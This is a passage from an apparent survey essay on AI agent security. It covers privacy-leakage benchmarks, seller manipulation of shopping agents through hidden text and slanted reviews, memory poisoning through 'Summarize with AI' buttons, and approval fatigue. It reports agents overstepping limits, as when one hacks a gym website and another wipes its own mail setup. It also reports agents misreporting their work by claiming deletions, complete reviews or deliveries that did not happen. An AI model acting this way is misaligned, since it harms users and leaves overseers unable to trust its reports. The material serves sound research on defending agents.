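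The profiles made the minimiser's job easier than it would be in a real mailbox, because each fact had its own labelled field. A calendar entry reading "cardiologist until 4, train at 5" is harder to split into separate facts. The design guarantees that the outside party cannot influence the minimiser's selection, but not that the selection is right, because the minimiser is a language model without formal guarantees.

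### How often agents disclose too much

Tests from 2026 suggest that unwanted disclosure is common even without an attack. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra found a sensitive background-check record among the documents and included it in the update.

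The share of tasks in which an agent leaked at least one protected item ranged from 32.5 percent, for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, to 94.4 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Running each task five times raised these rates by 4 to 19 percentage points. Leak rates also varied widely by type of information, averaging 84.7 percent for personal preferences, 76.5 percent for booking details and 17.1 percent for credit-card information. The agents seem to have learned that some strings of digits are sensitive, but much less about which ordinary facts are appropriate to share in which contexts. Calendars leaked more than any other source, which is directly relevant to the medical appointment.

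In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace of six applications. Each scenario listed items the agent's message had to include and items it had to leave out. For example, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies list, but the shopping list on the screen also includes personal items. On average, the agents leaked information in 67.9 percent of runs.

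A high task-completion score did not predict low leakage. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6 percent of scenarios and leaked in 98.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2 percent and leaked in only 13.7 percent, so an agent can be useful without passing on whatever it finds. Three simple interventions reduced leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points in runs where the agent attempted the task, and agents also included more of the required items. That is more encouraging than an earlier result from Chaudhuri's team, whose changes to the agents' standing instructions did not help much on AgentDAM, a benchmark of unnecessary disclosure by web agents.

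Both 2026 tests evaluate what leaves the agent. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates the earlier steps. It uses 62 scenarios about a fictional user, Emma, and records the five parameters for every transfer: from Emma to the agent, from the agent to a tool, from the tool back to the agent, and from the agent to the final recipient. In one scenario, Emma asks the agent to tell her manager that she is sick. The agent needs the manager's address and perhaps the times of Emma's meetings, but its searches also return fertility appointments and emails about IVF.

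Across seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the final message contained something inappropriate in 24 to 40 percent of scenarios. When every step is counted, 82 to 94 percent of scenarios had at least one violation. Most violations arose when Emma's instruction or a tool's output included more than the task needed. Fewer came from the agent's own queries, and fewer still from the final message alone. These rates depend on how violations are counted. For GPT-4.1, a keyword search found them in 61 percent of scenarios, but a language model that judged each transfer by its five parameters found them in 92 percent.

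The higher range includes cases in which Emma's own assistant read her calendar and told nobody, which many users would not call a privacy violation. Whether this access matters depends partly on how far users trust the provider with what the agent reads. It does matter for attacks, because the context-hijacking results show how readily an agent can give up whatever it holds. An agent whose final message leaks nothing may still leak the information when someone asks for it.

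The problem predates agents. Mireshghallah's benchmark ConfAIde (2023) included meetings in which some participants did not know what others knew. GPT-3.5 revealed secrets 95 percent of the time and GPT-4 22 percent. In half of the failures, the model acknowledged that the matter was private and revealed it anyway. Mireshghallah argued in 2025 that larger models alone would not fix this, and capable agents still varied widely in 2026, which is consistent with her argument. Targeted training may do better. *Loyal Agents* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning on a small set of invented examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure while maintaining task performance.

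### Google's research agenda

The fullest statement of the contextual position came from a Google workshop in New York in November 2025. Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* announced the resulting report in October 2026 and described directions at the system, model and user levels. According to Park (2026), a Korean summary for the developers' forum PyTorchKR, the report has 116 pages and 66 authors, including Nissenbaum, and lists 51 open problems. It contains no new model or performance figures.

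The report requires a trustworthy agent to have utility, privacy and security, with or without an attacker. Utility means that the agent performs its task accurately, privacy means that it shares information appropriately, and security means that its other actions do no harm. In one of the report's four threat models, everyone means well. The other three have a malicious party, which may be the user, the outside environment or a model corrupted in training.

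In one case under that last heading, in Australia in August 2026, an AI assistant hacked a gym's website to book its user an exercise class. The agent was faithfully pursuing the user's request. According to Park, the report treats the failure as a breach of social norms that should have taken priority over that request. On this account, the user's permission does not determine whether an action was secure.

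At the system level, the main design is a contextual policy engine, which checks each proposed action before it runs and allows it, refuses it or asks the user. At the model level, the agent reasons about what is appropriate. In posts from the month of the workshop, Bagdasarian (2025) presented such reasoning and reference monitors as two ways to apply the same policies. At the user level, products now depend on asking people to confirm risky actions, but people tire of confirming, especially when one agent hands work to others. Bagdasarian listed designing new kinds of interaction among the problems still to solve.

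The report also takes an unusual view of prompt injection. Because outside instructions are not always harmful, its test is whether the agent's action fits the setting, rather than whether the agent followed an outsider's words. If a comment on a children's website tells visitors not to swear, an agent posting there should comply. An agent may also follow a conference page's directions for getting the reduced rate.

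### When norms conflict

Any policy of this kind needs a source of norms, and people disagree about what the norms are. One user would readily tell a conference organiser about a medical appointment that another would be mortified to disclose. Bagdasarian's list of open problems includes how to know what is appropriate and how to decide who is right when several agents interact.

Guo and colleagues leave contested items off their list of protected information. A language model played three people with different attitudes to privacy, from strict to unconcerned, and judged each item three times in each role. An item stayed on the list only if all three characters considered its disclosure inappropriate. A second check compared the disclosure with the text of a privacy law or policy. This is a sensible way to build a test, because an agent that fails it has probably done something few people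 would defend, but it gives no guidance for contested cases.

AirGapAgent avoids the conflict differently, by using a short privacy instruction to represent both the community's norms and the user's preference, so the two cannot diverge in the experiments. Bagdasarian and colleagues leave the full analysis of norms to future work.

Defenders can reply that the agent should follow widely shared norms where they exist and ask the user about the rest. That works reasonably well when the information concerns only the user. In the recruiting example, the user is the recruiter but the information is about the candidate. The recruiter might be happy for the background check to go to the manager, but the recruiter's permission would not make the disclosure appropriate. A policy based only on the user's wishes would miss this conflict. Contextual integrity can identify it, because it treats the subject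 of the information as a separate party, but it does not give the agent's developer a procedure for resolving it.

### Judging context under attack

When an agent decides by context, an attacker can deceive it about the context. A model that must never reveal a certain secret can refuse every request for it, but a personal assistant must reveal medical details to a doctor, so an attacker who wants them only has to pass as one. Bagdasarian and colleagues consider this kind of attack harder to defend against than attempts to extract information that must never be revealed, and the fall from 94 to 45 percent supports their view.

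Their answer, and Conseca's, is to make the judgement before the agent reads any untrusted text and to keep it fixed afterwards. This protects the judgement from manipulation but leaves the model with less information, which Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge as a fundamental limitation. If the user says "do what my manager's email asks", a policy generator that cannot read the email cannot determine which actions to permit. Letting it read more would produce better policies but also expose it to attack. CaMeL has much the same difficulty, so contextual policies do not remove this problem but move it to the stage where the policy is written.

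Some opponents don't need to misrepresent the setting. *Loyal Agents* considers agents that deal with a party whose interests are opposed to the user's and who looks for information to use against her. The paper says contextual norms do not capture this threat. For example, a hotel's sales agent might ask the user's agent what she is willing to pay. Budget is a normal topic when booking a room, so the agent's answer could satisfy every norm of the setting and still cost her 40 euros a night.

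### Tests built from invented scenarios

All three 2026 tests use invented people with invented data, and their designers looked for situations likely to cause leaks. Goel and Gurevych started from 28 handwritten requests. Software then generated variants and favoured those in which a trial agent finished the task and disclosed something it shouldn't have. Guo and colleagues had a model rewrite their instructions in ways known to invite disclosure, such as asking for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents. The rewritten instructions never asked for protected information. Leak rates from such tests do not estimate how often agents leak in daily use, and Goel and Gurevych say that theirs should be used only to rank agents.

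It is less clear whether the lists of inappropriate items match what real people expect. Two human annotators agreed closely with Goel and Gurevych's automatic scoring, but this only checks that the software scored the agents' messages correctly, not that the users would have minded. The high leakage of personal preferences in AgentCIScope could show that agents disclose ordinary facts too readily, and could also partly reflect that people have looser expectations about such facts than the simulated characters did.

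Researchers have good reason to use invented data, since collecting real mailboxes for an experiment would raise serious privacy concerns, as Bagdasarian and colleagues note. The comparisons between agents are also still valid despite the objection, because every agent in a test faced the same lists and some leaked several times as often as others. Researchers can improve the lists by asking people directly, and Goel and Gurevych cite work from 2016 that collected privacy norms from crowds of respondents. Until the newer benchmarks do this on a large scale, they show that agents differ greatly in restraint more reliably than they show how often agents violate their users' expectations.

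### The hotel booking judged by context

The medical appointment is the clearest addition to the list of failures. It would be a privacy failure under Google's workshop report, and the cancelled booking would be a security failure, but the report requires an agent to avoid both, with or without an attacker. The cancellation counts as a failure because removing a reservation was not part of the task of making one. The stolen passport scan also counts, since the norms of hotel booking don't call for sending a guest's passport to a stranger.

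This definition covers the steered booking less well. If the test is whether the resulting action suits the setting, reserving a room within budget near the venue passes. One can object that hidden text is an improper way to influence a guest, but that objection concerns how the agent decided rather than what it did. The definition also mostly excludes the false report of a booking. The message goes to the right person about the right subject, and its only fault is that it is untrue, which would be a failure of utility under the workshop report's definitions.

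Favouring a hotel that pays the provider could count as a security failure if the norms of the setting require an assistant to disclose its commissions. But the policy would have to include that norm, and in the designs built so far, someone who works for the developer writes the policy. Park lists four threat models, and the provider is not the malicious party in any of them.

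## Security as answers and choices that outsiders have not corrupted

A hotel that uses hidden text to steer an agent into booking a room may break no access rule, and the room may suit the user. Some researchers still count this as a security failure because of how the agent came to choose the room. They want agents to have output integrity, which means that no unauthorized party has corrupted an agent's answers, choices or stored beliefs.

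One reason for this view is that users delegate judgement to agents as well as access to their money. When a user asks an agent to find and book a hotel, an outsider who controls the agent's choice can direct her money without obtaining her payment card. She is unlikely to notice, because she doesn't see which hotel the agent would otherwise have recommended. Limits on tools help little, since the agent needs permission to book rooms to do its job. Many people are already exposed. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 23 percent of US consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

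In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) argues that, of the three classic security aims, the industry is good at availability and is working on confidentiality but has never properly solved integrity. Without integrity, the other two only give people private and reliable access to wrong data. He distinguishes read attacks, in which an adversary learns a person's data, from write attacks, in which the adversary adds to it or changes it.

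Schneier's remedy is a personal data store, separate from any AI model, where the user can see and correct the data her agents rely on. He works on this kind of technology at a company called Inrupt, so he has a stake in the proposal. The store would protect the user's preferences and history, but not what her agent reads on a hotel's web page.

### Two older theories of integrity

Kenneth Biba set out the first formal theory of integrity in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Work on military computers had concentrated on who may read information, and Biba wanted to cover who may change it. In his definition, a part of a system has integrity if others can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is a good one. An outsider could sabotage such a part directly, by overwriting its data, or indirectly,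 by supplying it with false data, which Biba compared to hiding poison in food.

Biba's best-known policy gives every program or piece of data x an integrity level il(x). A program s may read data o only when il(s) ≤ il(o), and may change it only when il(o) ≤ il(s). A program therefore never reads data less trusted than itself or changes data more trusted than itself. In a milder version, a program may read anything, but its level then becomes min(il(s), il(o)). The integrity labels in FIDES follow much the same rule.

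In 1987, the computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, complained that earlier security work had favoured confidentiality, which the defence establishment needed, over integrity, which businesses needed. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists the three elements of their policy: well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

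A well-formed transaction changes data only through an approved procedure that keeps the records consistent. Separation of duties keeps the records matched to what actually happened. One employee orders goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third pays, so falsifying a delivery record takes more than one dishonest person. Clark and Wilson also required that untrusted input, such as figures a clerk types in, go through an approved procedure that either turns it into valid data or rejects it.

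NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning applies the idea to AI by listing integrity violations among attackers' objectives, alongside availability breakdowns and privacy compromises. An integrity violation makes a system's output serve the adversary's purpose instead of the intended one. A recommendation steered by an attacker is therefore an integrity violation even if no data leaks.

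### Why the choice must depend on untrusted text

Biba's rule is too strong for the hotel task. Let r be the user's request, u the text that hotels have written, and C(r, u) the hotel the agent chooses. Full protection from untrusted text would require C(r, u) = C(r, u′) for every u and u′. Hotels could not corrupt the choice of an agent that met this condition, but people would not want to use it because it would book the same hotel whatever prices and vacancies the pages listed.

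A more useful condition is that hotels may influence the choice only through facts they are entitled to supply, such as their prices, vacancies and facilities. If F(u) is the set of those facts, then C(r, u) = C(r, u′) whenever F(u) = F(u′). If a hotel rewrites its page without changing those facts, the agent's choice should stay the same, so hidden commands and boasts should have no effect.

This condition would still let a hotel win by lying about its facilities. A second condition, closer to Clark and Wilson's concern, is that the facts the agent relies on are true. Recent experiments on shopping agents can serve as tests of both conditions, although their designers did not describe them that way.

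### How far sellers can move an agent's choice

True statements can strongly influence an agent's choices. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence of sales talk to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it in no more than half of trials. The smallest percentage premium at which this happened is the sentence's price-equivalent. The main tests covered seven models, two kinds of product and 113,472 trials.

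GPT-4o would pay 12.9 percent more for headphones described as a best-selling model chosen by over 10,000 customers, and 19.8 percent more for headphones described as recommended by audio experts. In another test, one description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product and the other said that 1 out of 10 returns it. The two statements give the same fact, yet GPT-4o preferred the first product until it cost 22.3 percent more, which breaches the condition that equal facts should lead to equal choices.

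If the best-seller premium held for hotels, one such sentence would let a hotel charge 147 euros when an identical rival charges 130, which is still within the user's limit of 150. But Buecheler and colleagues did not test travel, and some of their models, including GPT-4o, are well behind current ones. The effects also varied widely. The expert recommendation produced a premium of only 1.6 percent with Claude Sonnet, and the reframed return rate produced none with Llama-3.3-70B. A large premium can also mean that a model gives little weight to price, so these figures do not rank models by gullibility.

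An earlier experiment, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), also had agents choose between closely matched products. According to Buecheler and colleagues, the agents' choices shifted greatly and predictably when the experimenters changed prices, ratings, order or wording.

Text that contains no facts can also change how an agent ranks products. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) took products and reviews from two Chinese shopping sites, JD and Taobao, and added a sentence of general praise to a growing share of the reviews of the product an agent ranked last. The more reviews they altered, the higher the product rose, on both models they tested and on average across 20 product categories. Such praise is easy to hide because only about 20 percent of the genuine review text concerned concrete product features.

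Sellers can also manipulate recommendations with pictures. In one case study in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), every model tested preferred a G-Shock watch to a cheaper one. The researchers then altered the cheaper watch's picture so that a model's internal representation of it resembled its representation of a $10,000 Rolex. Every model tested reversed its recommendation.

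In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of harm to users. They studied generative engine optimisation, which means rewriting web content so that AI systems give it more prominence. They wrote 600 shopping requests with checkable requirements and collected real products and web sources for each. For each request, they picked three products that were not the best choice and rewrote one seller-controlled source about one of them at a time. The 22 kinds of rewrite included false claims, omitted drawbacks, sales pages styled as independent guides, and instructions aimed at the model. The control was a truthful text of the same format and length.

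The open-weight model Gemma 4 31B put the inferior product among its top three in 3.4 percent of cases with the truthful text, and in an average of 79.6 percent with the eight most realistic kinds of rewrite. Its first choice broke one of the user's firm requirements in 75.6 percent of cases, up from 16.9 percent. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most robust model in the study, put the inferior product among its top three in 72.6 percent of cases, up from 4.6 percent.

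The rewrite that worked best on Gemma left out a drawback, added language that sounded like evidence, and used prominent formatting. It did not falsely claim that the product met the user's needs or give the model any instructions. These tests gave each model a fixed shortlist with one doctored source, so the rates do not measure how often sellers mislead agents on the open web. The tests do show that text alone can leave a user with a product that fails her stated requirements.

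### What could replace independence

A designer can start by limiting which facts each source may supply. The hotel's page could provide its room price and cancellation terms, while a map service supplies the distance to the venue. Hidden text on the page that makes the hotel seem nearer would then have no effect, because the agent never takes distances from hotels. This would close part of the gap CaMeL leaves when a quarantined model returns a false value. It works less well for qualities such as quietness, where the hotel's own description may be the only source.

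Corroboration can help with those if the sources are independent. Hou and colleagues propose a filter that extracts claims about concrete features from reviews, discards general praise and merges repeated claims, so that fifty reviews praising the same battery count once. The filter reduced manipulation in their tests, but it does not check whether a claim is true. It also treats complaints about noise from fifty guests the same as a complaint from one.

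The agent also needs to know where each claim came from (its provenance). The seller's page that Wen and colleagues styled as a buyer's guide would look like an independent opinion to an agent that did not know the seller wrote it. Biba had already observed that detecting indirect sabotage requires knowing both where information originated and the path it took. On the web, a signature can establish which site published a review, but rarely who paid for it.

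Finally, someone can endorse a source for a particular purpose, as FIDES and Prudentia allow. Clark and Wilson's approved procedure for untrusted input is an early version of this. A user might accept a booking site's guest ratings as a basis for choosing between hotels, but not for exceeding her budget. Each endorsement makes the agent more useful but also gives attackers another source to target.

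The best simple defence in SafeGEO combines several of these ideas by requiring the model to record, before ranking the products, which sources supported each important claim and which contradicted it. This reduced how often the inferior product appeared in the top three from 79.6 to 49.9 percent for Gemma and from 78.3 to 39.1 percent for Qwen3.6-27B. Telling the models to disregard instructions in the source text had almost no effect, lowering Gemma's rate by 2.2 percentage points and raising Qwen's by 3. Defences against prompt injection target commands, whereas most of these rewrites worked by distorting the evidence. Even with the better defence, the rates remained many times higher than with truthful text.

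### Memory poisoning

An outsider can also corrupt a choice long before the agent makes it. In memory poisoning, someone plants an instruction or a false fact in the memory that an assistant keeps between conversations. The attack on ChatGPT's Memories feature used this method to steal conversations, but the same method can change recommendations without leaking anything.

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports that companies already try to write promotional material into AI assistants' memory. Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to do this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The companies typically put the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember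 the company as a trusted source. Free tools generate such buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to grow a business.

Suppose the user of the hotel agent clicked a button like this on a travel blog in March, and her assistant stored a note that a certain hotel chain is the most reliable. When she asks for a conference hotel in June, the agent will favour that chain because it treats the note as her own preference, even if every page it reads in June is accurate. Checking those pages would not reveal the problem. She may not remember the click, and she has no particular reason to inspect the assistant's memory.

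The button also defeats provenance labels based only on where text arrives. The request appears in the box where the user types, so a system that trusts everything in that box will label the company's words as hers. A sound label would have to record who wrote the text and stay attached when the assistant stores the text as a memory. Each memory would then have something like the audit trail that Clark and Wilson wanted for business records.

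Microsoft did not measure how many of the attempts succeeded. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer occur. The findings are therefore better evidence of what companies want to do than of how many assistants they have corrupted. Schneier predicted in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (March 2026) that such manipulation was "going to be big business".

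*AI Agent Traps*, a taxonomy by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, places memory poisoning in a wider set of attacks that use web content to mislead agents. It sorts these attacks by target: perception, reasoning, memory and learning, action, groups of agents, or the human overseer. Hidden commands attack perception, while slanted wording attacks reasoning and need not contain any command. In one experiment the paper cites, shopping agents that had first read anxiety-inducing stories chose less nutritious groceries, although the stories contained no information about food.

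The memory class in Franklin and colleagues' paper includes entries that look harmless when the agent stores them and cause damage only when it retrieves them for a later task. The paper cites a test in which such attacks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time while leaving the agents' ordinary behaviour largely unchanged. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, Franklin wrote that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper itself describes the attacks on groups of agents and on human overseers as more theoretical.

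Poisoned memory might also spread between users. In *VirusCascade* (2026), the attacker is a merchant who can edit only his own product's description. The recommender agents keep lasting records and update them collectively, so he hopes his wording will enter those records and promote the product to many customers who never read the description.

### Where persuasion becomes intrusion

The main objection to output integrity is that persuasion is not an intrusion. A travel agent who recommends a hotel because of its attractive brochure has not been attacked, and the hotel did nothing wrong by printing it. Sellers will write for AI readers as they have long written for search engines. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) includes a test in which one model, instructed not to invent features, rewrites a product's description to appeal to another model that does the buying. If every such rewrite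 were an attack, security teams would have to police marketing, and the word "breach" would lose most of its meaning.

Defenders of output integrity therefore need a way to distinguish attacks from persuasion. They could count any concealed text as an attack. This rule would catch white text on a white background but miss a false claim printed in large letters. It would also catch some innocent material, since web pages contain descriptions for screen readers that sighted visitors never see. Banning text addressed to the model would be a worse rule, because the most effective rewrite on both Gemma and Qwen in SafeGEO contained no such text, and a useful agent must follow some directions it finds on web pages.

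Buecheler and colleagues use truthfulness as their test, which makes a fabricated distance an attack but not a true sales figure. This matches how people usually judge advertising, but an agent would need to check claims against the world to apply it. The test also gives little guidance on the altered watch picture, which asserts nothing, or on a request to remember a company.

A line based on who owns what the outsider changes is easier to defend. A hotel owns its web page, but the assistant's memory and the instructions it works from belong to the user. Planting a note in either is an unauthorised modification in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, even if the company is respectable and the note is accurate. The user did not authorise the change by clicking the button, because she agreed to a summary and not to a lasting change in her preferences. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, which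 stays on a person's computer without informed consent and keeps showing advertisements, and the comparison seems fair.

The same reasoning covers commands hidden in a hotel's page, since they work by passing as the user's own instructions. The altered watch picture is also fairly easy to classify, because it offers no reason a person could consider for preferring the watch and succeeds only by exploiting a defect in the model. False claims about price or location are deception, but they count as attacks only if security should protect the user's reliance on such claims. Biba took this view in 1977 when he listed false data among the threats to integrity.

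Some persuasion is true and visible, such as a seller's statement that 9 out of 10 buyers keep a product. It is hard to call that seller an intruder. Yet an agent that pays 22 percent more because of the statement serves its user badly, and a developer can try to keep such wording from affecting the agent's choices without accusing the seller of anything. That work counts as security only if a security failure can occur without an attacker.

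These distinctions may be hard to apply in practice. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that traps are often indistinguishable from harmless persuasive language. A monitor cannot distinguish the two if its only evidence is a flattering page and a booking within budget.

### Which failures count as corruption by outsiders

The steered booking is the central case for this view. It counts as a security failure when hidden text or false information produced the choice, even if the hotel turns out to be pleasant and within budget. The stolen passport scan also counts, because hidden text corrupted the agent's decision before the agent sent the scan.

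The disclosure of the medical appointment does not count as a security failure under this definition, since no outsider shaped the message. The cancelled booking does not count either, if the agent judged it redundant without anyone's interference. Biba would have treated the cancellation as an internal threat, caused by an incorrect program, and left it to the people who verify programs.

The agent's report of a booking that does not exist would fail Clark and Wilson's older test, which requires records to match the world whether error or malice is to blame. The newer definition counts only corruption by outsiders, so it would not cover the false report unless the hotel's site had shown the agent a fake confirmation.

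If an agent favours a hotel that pays its provider, that is a security failure in this sense only if the provider has no right to shape the choice. The provider wrote the agent's instructions, so it is not an outsider in the usual sense.

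## Security as trust that the user can safely place in the agent

An agent that no outsider has corrupted can still tell its user that it booked a room when the booking failed. Definitions of security based on limits on actions, contextual norms or protection from outsiders handle this false report poorly, because the agent sends it to the right person and no attacker wrote it. Another definition counts it as a security failure by treating the user's reliance on the agent as part of the system to be secured. Under this definition, an agent is secure only if its user can safely act on what it asks her and tells her.

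The best argument for this view comes from the designs that enforce limits. CaMeL, AirGapAgent and Google's contextual policy engine all refer some decisions to the user, which makes her part of the trusted computing base. If she approves whatever appears on her screen, the monitor will allow actions she should have refused.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the confidence a user feels in an agent, and trustworthiness is how much the agent deserves it. A user's behaviour is a poor guide to either. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) cites a warning against treating people's acceptance of an agent's work as a sufficient measure of trust. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest one reason is that users may keep approving out of habit, tiredness or a need to get on with their work.

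Trusting an agent too much or too little causes harm. A user who trusts it too much may arrive at a hotel that has no room for her. One who trusts it too little may check everything herself, and so gain nothing from delegating, or dismiss a true warning that a booking failed. Hed Kovetz, the security expert who will not trust Muse or Dots with his accounts, also told CBS News that he would love to have the help. If such agents deserve more trust than he gives them, he is losing that help needlessly. If they don't, their current users are at risk. Making an agent seem more reassuring would help only if it deserves more trust than it gets.

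The idea has a long history in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include psychological acceptability, which means that a protection mechanism should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. The mechanism should also match how the user thinks about what she wants to protect, because she will make errors if she has to translate her thinking into a very different language.

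Many approval prompts require that translation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command is short and looks ordinary, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Later research on usable security also found that people habitually ignore warnings they have seen too often.

### How approval prompts lose their force

A coding agent may ask permission before every command that could change something. Nearly all of these commands are harmless, so the user learns that reading each prompt takes time and rarely changes her answer. She starts to approve without reading, or she switches the prompts off. When a dangerous command appears, its prompt looks the same as the harmless ones. This problem is usually called approval fatigue.

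Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts in its programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97 percent. These rates alone are little evidence that users approve prompts carelessly, because a user who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97 out of 100 if 97 were safe.

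The later article reports a more informative experiment. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

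Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than working developers. But their lack of risk can't easily explain the decline during sessions, since they had nothing to lose at the start either.

Experienced users also turn off the approval prompts more often than new users do. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range of experience, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy,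 from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reproduced by The Greek Courier, suggests that trust accumulates steadily, but it also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the change may only be users setting up the product as they prefer. Fatigue would also produce the same curve. The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users still pay attention, but it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

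All these rates come from coding agents. The closest evidence for everyday tasks is an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as purchases and messages, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action let through about 40 percent of those 7. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because over a third of the actions were unwanted and the prompts described actions in terms a layperson could follow.

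### How a manipulated agent makes a harmful step look routine

Suppose hidden text on a hotel's page says that guests must send a passport scan to hold the conference rate. The agent accepts this as part of its task, tells the user that the hotel needs a copy of her passport, and asks whether to send it. She would be wary of the same request in a stranger's email, but this one comes from an assistant she chose, about a booking she asked for, and some hotels do ask for passport copies. She never sees the text that prompted the question. The security organisation OWASP includes this kind of exploitation of user trust in its list of risks for agents.

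In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice when someone has turned an agent against them. The 303 participants each did three tasks with agents the researchers had compromised. In a travel task, for instance, an altered tool description made the agent inflate one company's price so that the attacker's preferred company looked better.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6 percent of those who had seen a single disclaimer at the start said yes or were unsure. The share rose to 20 percent with a reminder beside every answer and to 25 percent with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. Technical expertise did not help, and in one coding task none of the specialists noticed the attack, compared with 8.1 percent of general users.

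The study used invented tasks and measured what people noticed, which is a weaker test than whether they would have approved a payment from their own account. Even so, three in four people missed the problem when the software interrupted them and prompted them to look.

One reason may be that people judge the agent's actions partly by its own account of them, which they usually read first. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic gives the model that reviews the agent's actions the user's messages and the tool calls, but withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

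### When the report contradicts the world

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that reported success when they had failed. The study used six agents set up with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Each had its own virtual machine, lasting memory, email and access to a group chat, and could run any command and rewrite its own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents, some as ordinary users and others as attackers.

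A researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it wiped its own local email setup and said the secret was gone. Ash's owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the email company's website, which the local reset had not affected. He had to reinstall the agent's mail software.

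In another case, Ash assured a researcher that it had deleted his details. It had removed them from its memory files, but the text of the current conversation still contained them. Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent's misreport differs from a chatbot's wrong answer because it creates a false record of the system's state, which people and other software may rely on in later decisions. The study was designed to show that such failures exist, so it gives no failure rates. Its agents were also early prototypes with unusually wide access.

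In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. They counted a file as covered if the agent received even one distinctive line of it. Even by that lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed completeness missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

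Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of 435 work reports from real coding sessions. In a separate set of claims that users had challenged, most of the problems were overstatements of success. One agent said its change ensured certain database tables would exist. The developer discovered the problem only by restarting the server himself and getting the same errors as before. The agent's new code was discarding every instruction that would have created a table.

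False reports can also conceal an attack. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) placed a file where it would run instead of a genuine software component. The file ran in 62 trials. In 46 of them, the agent expressed awareness of a risk in its working text, but only 13 of the 62 final reports, which are what a user would read, mentioned the security issue. Three of those 13 reports denied that the file had run, including one after 19 recorded executions.

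Training may contribute to the problem. *EnvOpt* (2026) compares two training runs in which a tool rejected an agent's attempt to deliver audio clips. One agent admitted the failure, while the other claimed that it had delivered them. Both later delivered the clips and received the same full reward, because the automatic check covered only the final state. Training this way does not reward a model for reporting its failures truthfully.

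### Plans, questions, undo and receipts

Readable plans move the user's decision to the start of the task. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. In its reply to the same US government request that Perplexity answered, Anthropic (2026) recommends plans for this reason and concedes that they work only when short enough to read. A plan for the hotel task could fit in five lines, and a sixth line about cancelling another booking would stand out. The plan could not warn her about a demand that the agent will encounter only when it opens a hotel's page.

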